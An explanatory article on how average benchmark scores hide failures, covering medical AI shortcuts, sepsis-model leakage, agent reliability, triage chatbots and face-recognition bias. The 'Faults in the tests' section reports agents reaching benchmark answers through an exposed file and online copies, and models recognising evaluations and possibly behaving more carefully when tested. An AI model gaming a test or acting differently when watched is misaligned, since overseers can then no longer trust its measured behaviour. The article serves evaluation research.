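Models can also pick up cues from the form of a test. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six large models, all of which accept text and images, on multiple-choice medical questions. Each question comes with a short case history and one or more pictures, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash. When the researchers removed the pictures, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 80.9 to 67.6 percent on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6 to 82.9 percent on questions from the medical journal *JAMA*.

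A doctor could make some diagnoses from the case history alone, so a good score without the picture isn't necessarily a fault in the model. But it does make the *JAMA* score weak evidence that the model can read medical images.

The researchers therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the picture. Random guessing would score 20 percent. GPT-5 scored 66.3 percent with the pictures and 37.7 percent without them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well, with 67.4 and 37.1 percent. The models may have guessed the more common diagnoses, or memorised questions and answers that are available online. An older model, GPT-4o, had the lowest score without pictures, 3.4 percent, because it usually refused to answer. A doctor would want a model to refuse when it has not seen the image.

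To find out what the models were using, Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong answers with irrelevant options from other questions. Without the pictures, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20 percent, the rate expected from guessing. The advantage had therefore come from familiar combinations of question and options. With the pictures, the change made the questions easier, and GPT-5's accuracy rose to 90.9 percent.

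When GPT-5 answered without the pictures, changing the order of the options lowered its score from 37.7 to 32 percent. The researchers take this as a sign that models rely on the position of answers, but the difference is only 10 questions. With the pictures, reordering raised the score by eight questions, which the researchers say may be random variation. The drop without pictures could also be partly chance, although other models did worse too.

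In the last test, the researchers took 40 questions and replaced each picture with one that made a previously wrong answer correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent. Gu and colleagues see this as evidence that models match pictures to familiar answers instead of interpreting them, but they concede that the new pictures may have been harder. The 51.7 percent score also means that GPT-5 often changed its answer to fit the new picture. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so the exact scores are dated, but anyone can run the same tests on newer models.

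### Leakage and the Epic sepsis model

Leakage occurs when a model's test data contain information about the answer that would not be available, or would no longer be useful, when someone needs the prediction. In one breast cancer competition that Liu and colleagues mention, patients' ID numbers correlated strongly with whether their tumours were malignant. Leakage can be harder to notice when the information comes from the people the model is supposed to help.

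Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that repeatedly calculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that the model had an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies and found an AUC of 0.65. According to that review, Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

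Part of the disagreement was about what counted as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the 2021 researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether the model's predictions added anything to what doctors already suspected. They studied 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre, 4.9 percent of which involved sepsis. They took orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a test for lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood during sepsis, as signs that clinicians already suspected the condition. In 85 percent of sepsis cases, such an order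 came before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then calculated the model's performance three times, using fewer of its predictions each time.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those also made before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

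An AUC of 0.47 is no better than chance, and a precision of 5 percent is about what a hospital would get by flagging patients at random. The model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so a doctor who ordered them for suspected sepsis could raise the patient's score. The resulting alert would be correct, but the doctor would learn nothing new from it.

Leakage probably does not explain the whole drop, because predicting sepsis earlier is also harder. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and background information but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a loss of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for the Epic model. Perhaps more than half of the Epic model's loss would therefore have occurred without leakage.

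Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the model in different clinical settings and reported benefits for patients (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). This is compatible with what Kamran and colleagues found, because they measured only the model's predictions, and an alert could still help by reminding a busy team to act on a colleague's suspicion.

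Epic has since released a second version of its sepsis model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only predictions made before clinicians acted. With the threshold set to find 60 percent of cases, most alerts were still false, with precision between 13 and 26 percent. The results may also somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the study counted a case as sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and the alerts may have led them to do so more often. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

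### When the best model does worst

An obvious way to look for shortcuts is to test models on data from elsewhere. As with the remade ImageNet test, models that do better on the original data usually do better on new data too, even if all of them lose accuracy. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this pattern can hold on average even when it fails for most of the individual cases. Harmful shortcuts may therefore be more common than some researchers have inferred from the pattern.

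Suppose, for example, that model A is better than model B at the hospital where they were trained. At a new hospital they get these results:

| | First 750 patients | Other 250 patients | All 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A correct | 525 | 240 | 765 (76.5%) |
| Model B correct | 540 | 190 | 730 (73%) |

Model A is still the better one overall, but it does worse for three patients in four.

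In practice, nobody knows in advance which patients belong in which column. Salaudeen and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect to find them. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning data from a different source than the training data.) They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset, measured each model's accuracy on test data from the original source, and recorded which of the new cases it got right. The method then looks for a subset of *S* new cases on which the models with the highest original accuracy do worst. There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so the method gives each case a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to minimise

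correlation(original accuracy, accuracy on the weighted cases) + λ × (*S* − sum of the weights)²

The correlation is calculated across the models, after a standard transformation of the accuracies. The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size, and λ controls how strictly it does so.

With so many cases to choose from, a search like this might find a negative correlation by luck. The researchers therefore used one group of models to choose the cases and a separate group to measure the final correlation. They also checked that the method was not just collecting hard cases. If every model fails on a blurred X-ray, original accuracy makes no difference to the result. The correlation was close to zero for the cases that models most often got wrong, and it stayed strongly positive for random selections. Only the subsets chosen by the search had clearly negative correlations.

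In the largest example, models were trained on four collections of X-rays to recognise those without abnormal findings, then tested on a fifth. The correlation between the models' accuracy on the original collections and their accuracy on the new one was 0.86 across all 71,433 new X-rays. But in a subset of 55,000, more than three quarters of the total, it was −0.60. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest area or certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. For pictures of objects in different artistic styles, the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower contained only 6 percent of the new pictures.

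In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis (2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the model with the best average performance "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The range comes from the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. A correlation of that size means that better models tend to do worse on those subsets, but there are many exceptions, so the best model is not necessarily the worst there.

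The results on the subsets are also not direct proof that a model uses shortcuts. Comparing the subsets with the hardest cases accounts for random label errors, but the new hospital might also use a different convention for recording "no finding". The score of a model that had learned the old convention very well would then drop more than that of a mediocre model. Either way, a hospital that chooses the model with the better average score could end up with the one that is worse for most of its patients.

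### An agent that learned to run to the right

Shortcuts also affect systems that act. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained on a video game, CoinRun. The agent received a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still skilfully avoiding the obstacles.

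"Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward in every training level, just as two rules can get the same score on a test. But the marker rule becomes useless at the second hospital, while this agent kept all its skill and used it to pursue a goal its developers had not wanted. The researchers called this goal misgeneralization. It happened much less often when they placed the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels, which gave the agent some experience of levels where the two aims led to different actions.

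### How to look for a shortcut

The simplest method is masking, in which researchers hide the part of the input that should matter and check whether the model still performs well, as Liu and colleagues did with speech. Jouaiti and Ma cite a study in which covering the lungs on chest X-rays did not affect how well some models detected COVID-19. Training a new model on the masked data shows only that a shortcut exists, so it is better to test the original model on masked inputs as well. Masking can also miss a shortcut in the part that remains visible. For example, background noise continues while a person is speaking.

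Researchers can instead alter the suspected shortcut and leave the rest of the input unchanged. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used CLIP, a general image model, to classify types of truck. Accuracy fell from 85 to 80.5 percent when they added a logo to every picture. Such tests can show that a particular feature affects the output, but only if someone thinks to test that feature. The change may also make the task harder in other ways, as the swapped medical pictures may have done.

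Testing a model at a new site can expose a shortcut that no one has guessed. But if the new site follows the same practices as the old one, the shortcut will work there too. A drop in accuracy may not mean that the model relied on a shortcut, since the new cases may be harder. OODSelect shows that a model can have good average accuracy and still do badly for a large group.

Explanation methods try to show which parts of an input led to an output, often as a heat map over an image. Kauffmann and colleagues used one to examine a COVID-19 classifier with a balanced accuracy of 88.6 percent. The classifier was built on a model that had learned from many medical images. They found that this model treated pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as similar because both had text written on them. The test data came from two sources. The classifier made no mistakes on one, but on the other it wrongly flagged 40 percent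 of the people without the disease.

In that case a person could see the text on the heat map and recognise the problem. Salaudeen and colleagues note that AI systems can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray using features that people have not been able to identify. A heat map might highlight the lungs, as a doctor would hope, even if the model is using a pattern there that people cannot see. Delzer and Bender tested a tool that sorts large numbers of heat maps into groups so that an unusual strategy stands out. The tool had difficulty when the features were complex or when very few cases lacked the shortcut. In the invented hospital, only 25 of 1,000 X-rays show pneumonia without a marker, so a test set of 200 would contain about five, which is too few to judge whether a fix has worked.

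### Is a stable shortcut good enough?

Someone who only wants correct answers might not care how a model gets them. People also rely on cues they don't fully understand, and a cue that works everywhere may be as good as the intended feature. According to the Darmstadt survey, what counts as a shortcut depends on the task. A lake in the background is a shortcut if the model is supposed to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their appearance, but it is relevant if the task is to identify the habitat a bird lives in.

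This is a fair defence of some shortcuts, but the user needs a reason to expect the cue to last. Past accuracy is not one, because a hospital can change its markers at any time. Even an improvement in image processing can break a shortcut. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a defect-detection model for manufacturing that relied partly on fine detail in the background of images. When they resized the images with a better method, the share of defects the model missed rose from 4 to 26 percent.

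Salaudeen and colleagues object that a correlation can be stable on average and still harm particular groups. If most people in a job are men everywhere, a model that uses gender to recommend that job may do well on every test and still fail the women who would suit it. The marker rule has the same fault even at the hospital where it works best, since it misses every pneumonia patient without a marker.

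Even a stable shortcut can be useless, as with the Epic model. Doctors will continue to order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so a model that relies on those orders could stay accurate for years, in every hospital. But its alerts, which were supposed to make doctors suspect sepsis, would come after they already did. Similarly, a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk was accurate about the past because such patients had received intensive care.

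A stable shortcut can be good enough when the user needs only the answer, the people for whom it fails are few or easy to identify, and someone regularly checks that it still works. A program that sorts old photographs by the photographer's signature might meet those conditions. A program that diagnoses pneumonia from hospital markers on X-rays would not, because whoever put the marker there already suspected pneumonia.

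## What does an average score hide about chatbots and AI agents?

A model that takes no shortcuts can still fail in ways that its accuracy doesn't reveal. Chatbots and AI agents may answer the same question differently on different days. AI agents are language models that take actions such as searching the web, running code or changing a booking. Users also have to describe their problem to the system and understand its reply, and most tests leave out these steps.

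### Two agents with the same score

Suppose two agents each succeed on 80 percent of attempts. One always solves the same 80 percent of tasks and always fails the rest. The other has an 80 percent chance of success on every task. If a tester runs a benchmark once, as is usual, the two agents will get about the same score.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tell such agents apart by giving them each task several times. If *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, then

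outcome consistency = average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first agent therefore scores 1, and the second scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, the lowest possible score for an agent with 80 percent accuracy.

If its attempts are independent, the second agent has a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of solving a task five times in a row and a 99.97 percent chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. A developer who counts the best of five attempts would count almost every task as solved, but a customer who makes the same request once a week for five weeks will probably see it fail at least once.

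A company could learn which requests the first agent fails on and give those to its staff. When results are easy to check, as they often are with software, the second agent is the better choice because it can try again until it succeeds. Trying again doesn't help if the agent has already sent a refund to the wrong person.

### Fifteen agents, five attempts each

Rabanser and his colleagues at Princeton University took four aspects of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They used two benchmarks to test agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web searches, work with files and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, and another language model plays the customer.

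| Aspect | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five attempts at each task under the same conditions | Little improvement; smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so |
| Robustness | Tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most agents coped with failures and new formats; rewording hurt some far more than others |
| Predictability | Agents rated their own confidence after each task | Calibration improved; telling successes from failures generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
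| Safety | A language model checked the agents' actions for broken rules | The newest models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

The researchers conclude that accuracy rose rapidly over two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

Calibration can improve without making an agent's failures easier to find. For example, an agent that always reports the same confidence can be as well calibrated as the program that gave every X-ray a 20 percent chance of pneumonia. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also calculated an AUC, which here is the chance that a success has a higher confidence rating than a failure.

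Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard, lists overall scores for the 15 agents. The most accurate one succeeded on 80.0 percent of attempts, but its AUC was 0.54, hardly better than chance. Another agent succeeded on 74.6 percent and had the highest AUC, 0.75. A company whose staff can check only the doubtful results might do better with the less accurate agent.

The same list makes the agents look somewhat more consistent than the researchers' summary does. The four most accurate agents scored between 0.81 and 0.87 for outcome consistency, and the other 11 between 0.55 and 0.80. The agent with 80.0 percent accuracy scored 0.85, so it resembles the first invented agent more than the second. A task with one odd result in five contributes 0.36 to the average, and a task with two odd results contributes 0.04, so about 15 to 25 percent of this agent's tasks had mixed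 results. That may be acceptable if someone reviews the agent's work, but not if it pays out refunds unattended.

Consistency also doesn't show that an agent succeeds, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent on the list had an accuracy of 16.7 percent and a consistency of 0.80. Measuring only five attempts per task makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50 percent chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five attempts it would score about 0.2 on average.

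Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and that other researchers might choose different measures. They also turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, which may have made the agents more consistent than in ordinary use. The newest models on the dashboard are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Stronger models have come out since, and their reliability may differ.

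### Could accuracy become high enough?

Very high accuracy guarantees high outcome consistency, which partly supports the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable, making a separate measure of reliability unnecessary. According to the consistency formula, an agent with accuracy *a* can't have an outcome consistency below (2*a* − 1)². This minimum is 0.96 at 99 percent accuracy but only 0.36 at 80 percent, so agents that are 80 percent accurate can still differ widely in consistency.

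Rabanser and colleagues reply that the objection holds only when accuracy is nearly perfect, and that agents are still far from that on realistic tasks. In *New Paper*, their account of the research for a wider audience, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that reliability stops being a concern in unsupervised, high-stakes work only at 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy. Even at 99.9 percent, an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day would fail ten times a day.

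They also say they could be wrong, because reliability may be improving fast even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through their results would reach 100 percent within three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99 to 99.9 percent will be about as hard as going from 90 to 99 percent.

High accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be, but not how much damage each failure does. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks could format a date badly or delete a database in that one failure. The Princeton researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the rest of the time would look almost perfect on average.

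### Faults in the tests

An agent's score also depends on whether the test marks it correctly. If the answer key is wrong, a right answer counts as an error, and an agent that was confident in it looks overconfident. The airline part of τ-bench originally had 50 tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues report that other researchers found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong recorded answers or ambiguous instructions. They used only the remaining 26, on which accuracy was much higher and calibration was better than on the full set.

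*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline booking tasks, presumably because the right response to some requests is to leave the booking alone. Caban also cites an experiment with τ-bench's retail tasks in which success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Two agents whose scores differ by less than that may serve real customers equally well.

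Agents can also find a benchmark's answers. The Princeton researchers discovered that their GAIA setup had the correct answer in a file the agent could open, and that some agents had gone straight to websites with copies of the benchmark. They removed the answer from the file, blocked the common sites and reported the changes on the dashboard.

Some models also show signs of recognising that they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), describes more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. Even small clues can reveal a test. In the Princeton setup, folder names showed that the files came from GAIA. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, it will break fewer rules in the test than in use, and a larger test of the same kind would not correct the error. Recognition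 alone does not prove that the model behaves differently, so researchers have to remove or add clues and see whether its behaviour changes.

### When guessing pays

Accuracy scoring counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer because it does not match the recorded answer. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this rewards models for guessing and helps explain why chatbots state falsehoods with confidence.

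Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a probability *p* of being correct. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, answering has an expected score of

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

Saying "I don't know" scores 0. The model should therefore answer whenever *p* is above zero, even if it is almost certainly wrong.

Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. One model can answer 60 and guesses the other 40, so on average it gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Another answers 65 correctly and declines the other 35. The first model has higher accuracy, 70 percent to 65, even though it can answer fewer questions without guessing and makes 30 mistakes while the second makes none. Similarly, GPT-4o came last in the test of medical questions without their pictures because it usually refused to answer.

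A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If each one costs *c* points, answering has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is above zero only when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50 percent sure. The threshold rises to 75 percent with a three-point penalty and to 90 percent with a nine-point penalty. In the example, a one-point penalty would give the first model 40 points and the second 65.

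Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in their instructions, so that a model can adjust how cautiously it answers. The right penalty depends on the use, just as the harm from each kind of error did in the hospital example. A wrong drug dose is much worse than no answer, but a wrong suggestion for a crossword clue does little harm.

Penalties for wrong answers can help only if a model can predict its own errors to some degree. An agent with an AUC of 0.54 could follow the rule exactly and still decline tasks it would have solved almost as often as tasks it would have failed. A penalty that is too high also favours a model that declines nearly everything. A buyer learns more from separate figures for correct, wrong and declined answers than from any single score.

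### Chatbots with and without people

Medical tests usually give a chatbot a complete and clearly written case. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues examined what happens when ordinary people have to describe the case. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache on a night out. They agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

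The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of these situations, decide what to do and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases when they received the full scenarios directly, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using the models, which implies a rate of at most about 48 percent. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action, and about 43 percent of their responses were correct overall, compared with 56.3 percent for the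 models alone.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of the conversations, often because people had left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the person added more later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

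Even more was lost between the conversation and the final answer, since people using the models named a relevant condition about half as often as the models mentioned one. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were relevant, and people listed 1.33, of which 38.7 percent were relevant. People were therefore hardly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

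The scoring may explain part of the gap between models and people. An answer counted as a success if it included at least one relevant condition, so listing more conditions improved the chance of success, and people listed few. The participants were also imagining their symptoms. Someone who is really ill might describe them more fully, or might be too frightened to think clearly. The control group faced the same scenarios and scoring, so neither point explains why it did better.

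Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the result. The models sometimes scored above 80 percent on exam questions about conditions for which people using them scored below 20 percent. Tests in which a language model played the patient did not predict the result either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

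### Newer chatbots

The models in the Oxford study date from 2024. One of the researchers writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. But most of the later tests have no human users, so they can't show whether people now benefit more from using a chatbot.

Newer models are not always better at giving advice about seeking medical care. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compares 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, with ten attempts at each. The best model chose correctly between emergency care, other medical care and self-care 78 percent of the time, and accuracy did not improve overall with newer models. Health Capital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes tests that included GPT-5, in which most models never recommended self-care, so they could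 not help anyone decide whether to see a doctor.

Chatbots also still struggle when information is missing. TechTarget reports a study of 29 published cases in which GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest overall score, 78 percent. The models did well at the final diagnosis, when they had all the patient's data, but struggled at the beginning of a case, which is where a chatbot's user starts. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) found that seven models did about equally well on clean cases but not on rambling or contradictory ones.

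A chatbot's score can depend as much on the form of the test as on the model. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises people on how urgently they need care. Soon afterwards, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that the tool underestimated the urgency of 51.6 percent of emergencies. That figure represents 33 errors in 64 answers, from only four cases in 16 versions each. The researchers had told the model to choose one of four letters and not to ask any questions.

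In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the standard versions of the same cases to six other recent models. With the original instructions, the models underestimated the urgency in 17 percent of their answers to the four emergencies. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50 percent. When the models had to answer the rewritten cases with a single letter, it was 21 percent.

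Over all 60 cases, accuracy in these three formats stayed between 78.7 and 84.4 percent, so the overall average shows little of the differences on emergencies. Every error in the free answers to the four emergencies was a recommendation to get same-day care, which counted as "within 24–48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". Many free answers also made the urgency depend on something the patient should check first. In a real conversation the patient could reply, but a single-message test can't score that exchange.

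Fraile Navarro and colleagues found the opposite effect in an earlier experiment with their own asthma case. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer freely, and in none of the 25 trials when it had to answer with a letter. Neither format reliably gives models higher scores, so the 51.6 percent figure is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT Health would fail in use.

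A chatbot can also make up for some of what its users leave out. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a chatbot that discussed their own symptoms. One version let users lead the conversation, and the other four questioned them about their symptoms. The study counted the chatbot as correct if its five suggestions included the diagnosis that the user reported getting from a health professional. By this measure, the versions that asked questions were on average about 28 percent more accurate than the user-led one. Versions that asked the standard questions doctors learn did not differ significantly in accuracy from those that chose their own.

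This addresses the missing symptoms in the Oxford conversations, but not people's difficulty choosing among a chatbot's suggestions. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not the users' conclusions, and had no group without a chatbot. A trial in China was designed to score users' conclusions and include a group without a chatbot. It planned to have 6,360 people diagnose short cases before and after using either the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine, according to Syfrah (2025), a website that copies entries from a trial registry. The trial ended in July 2025, but the entry gives no results.

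## Who bears the errors when the average is good?

An overall score can conceal differences between people as well as between tasks. Suppose a system is right about 98 percent of the people in a group that makes up nine tenths of the population, and about 70 percent of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70% = 95.2%

Among 1,000 people, the system makes 18 mistakes about the 900 in the larger group and 30 about the other 100, so one tenth of the people bear 62.5 percent of the errors.

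The same average is compatible with much larger differences. Let *a* be the overall accuracy and *s* a group's share of the population. If every error falls on that group, its accuracy is

1 − (1 − *a*) / *s*

If all the errors of a system with 95.2 percent overall accuracy fell on a group that makes up a tenth of the population, its accuracy for that group would be 52 percent. If the group made up only 4.8 percent, the system could be wrong about every member.

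Developers who aim for a high average have little reason to correct such a difference. In the example, one extra percentage point of accuracy for the larger group raises the overall score as much as nine extra points for the smaller one.

### Face recognition since *Gender Shades*

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. IBM's program, which had the highest error rate, still classified 87.9 percent of all the faces correctly.

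Those programs are now of historical interest. They also classified faces, which is a different task from recognising a person, or deciding whether two photographs show the same individual. NIST regularly tests recognition algorithms that developers submit. In 2019, it found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rates at which algorithms missed real matches differed much less, often by a factor below three.

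Face recognition has improved a great deal since then. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) of NIST says that a search with a recent leading algorithm will always succeed if the person is in the database and the photographs are good enough, unaltered and not too far apart in time. Grother's caveats include demographic differences. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes the leading algorithms as very accurate but says their errors are generally still uneven across demographic groups. False positives are more common for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the very young and the old, though some algorithms show little difference between groups.

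With the same threshold for everyone, one of the algorithms wrongly matched different Polish men aged 20 to 35 in about 1 in 16,000 comparisons, but different Nigerian women over 65 in about 1 in 72.

Even much smaller rates matter when the police search a large database, because every person in it is another chance of a false match. NIST gives an invented example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men in the database. The software confuses two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, and it never confuses a woman with a man. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a search for a woman who is not in the database is

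1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^20,000 ≈ 18%

For a man it is only about 0.8 percent, although the database contains four times as many men. (Some search algorithms do not compare the photograph with every entry separately, so the formula does not apply to them.)

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes many missed matches to poor photographs, such as underexposed pictures of people with dark skin or pictures from a camera at the wrong height for a very tall person. But false positives differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, so better cameras would not remove those differences. One possible cause is that the training data included too few people from some groups.

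NIST advises users to set the threshold for the group with the most false positives. This protects that group but causes more missed matches.

### The Police National Database

British police forces use another kind of face recognition to identify suspects after a crime. They search the custody photographs in the Police National Database for faces similar to that of an unknown person in a picture, for example from a security camera. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software used for these searches, version 5.5 of a program from Cognitec.

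The laboratory had pictures of 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras or from the police cadets. It searched for them in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, which showed roughly equal numbers of Asian, black and white men and women. When the database contained a picture of the volunteer, that picture was the top result in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, or 99.91 percent.

This excellent result does not cover searches for people who are not in the database. Any match the software returns for them is wrong, so the police depend on a similarity threshold to exclude bad matches. In the table, the false positive rate is the share of these searches that returned at least one person above the threshold. The detection rate covers searches for people who were in the database.

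| Group | False positive rate, threshold 0.7 | False positive rate, threshold 0.8 | Detection rate, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Everyone | 32.6% | 2.7% | 91.9% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives for any group, but it missed 17 percent of black men and only 1 percent of Asian men.

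The laboratory points out that a false match affects someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the security camera picture. It adds that the two people usually belong to the same demographic group. A high false positive rate for black women is therefore mainly a risk to black women whose custody photographs the police have kept.

How many people from each group face this risk also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated this effect by weighting its searches to match arrest figures, with a threshold of 0.7. White men made up 69 percent of those arrests but 29 percent of the people wrongly placed at the top of the list. Asian men made up 7 percent of the arrests and 27 percent of these wrong matches, while black women made up 1 percent of the arrests and 9 percent of the wrong matches. White men were still the largest group among the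 wrong matches, even though the software made far fewer mistakes per search for them. The real numbers will differ because the laboratory's database contained equal numbers from each group and the police database does not.

The real database is also about 100 times as large as the one in the test, so false matches at a given threshold may be much more common. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that it holds more than 19 million photographs. The article also reports that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. This gave investigators more leads, but people in the database who had nothing to do with the crime bore the risk of false matches.

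The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. The ICO called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), because its staff had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

The software tested was not the best available. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and has updated the program several times since. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the laboratory has also tested an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for a new national matching service.

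### Eight false alerts out of ten

The Metropolitan Police's live cameras use different software, and eight of their ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 were for black people. According to BBC News, the force said that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant.

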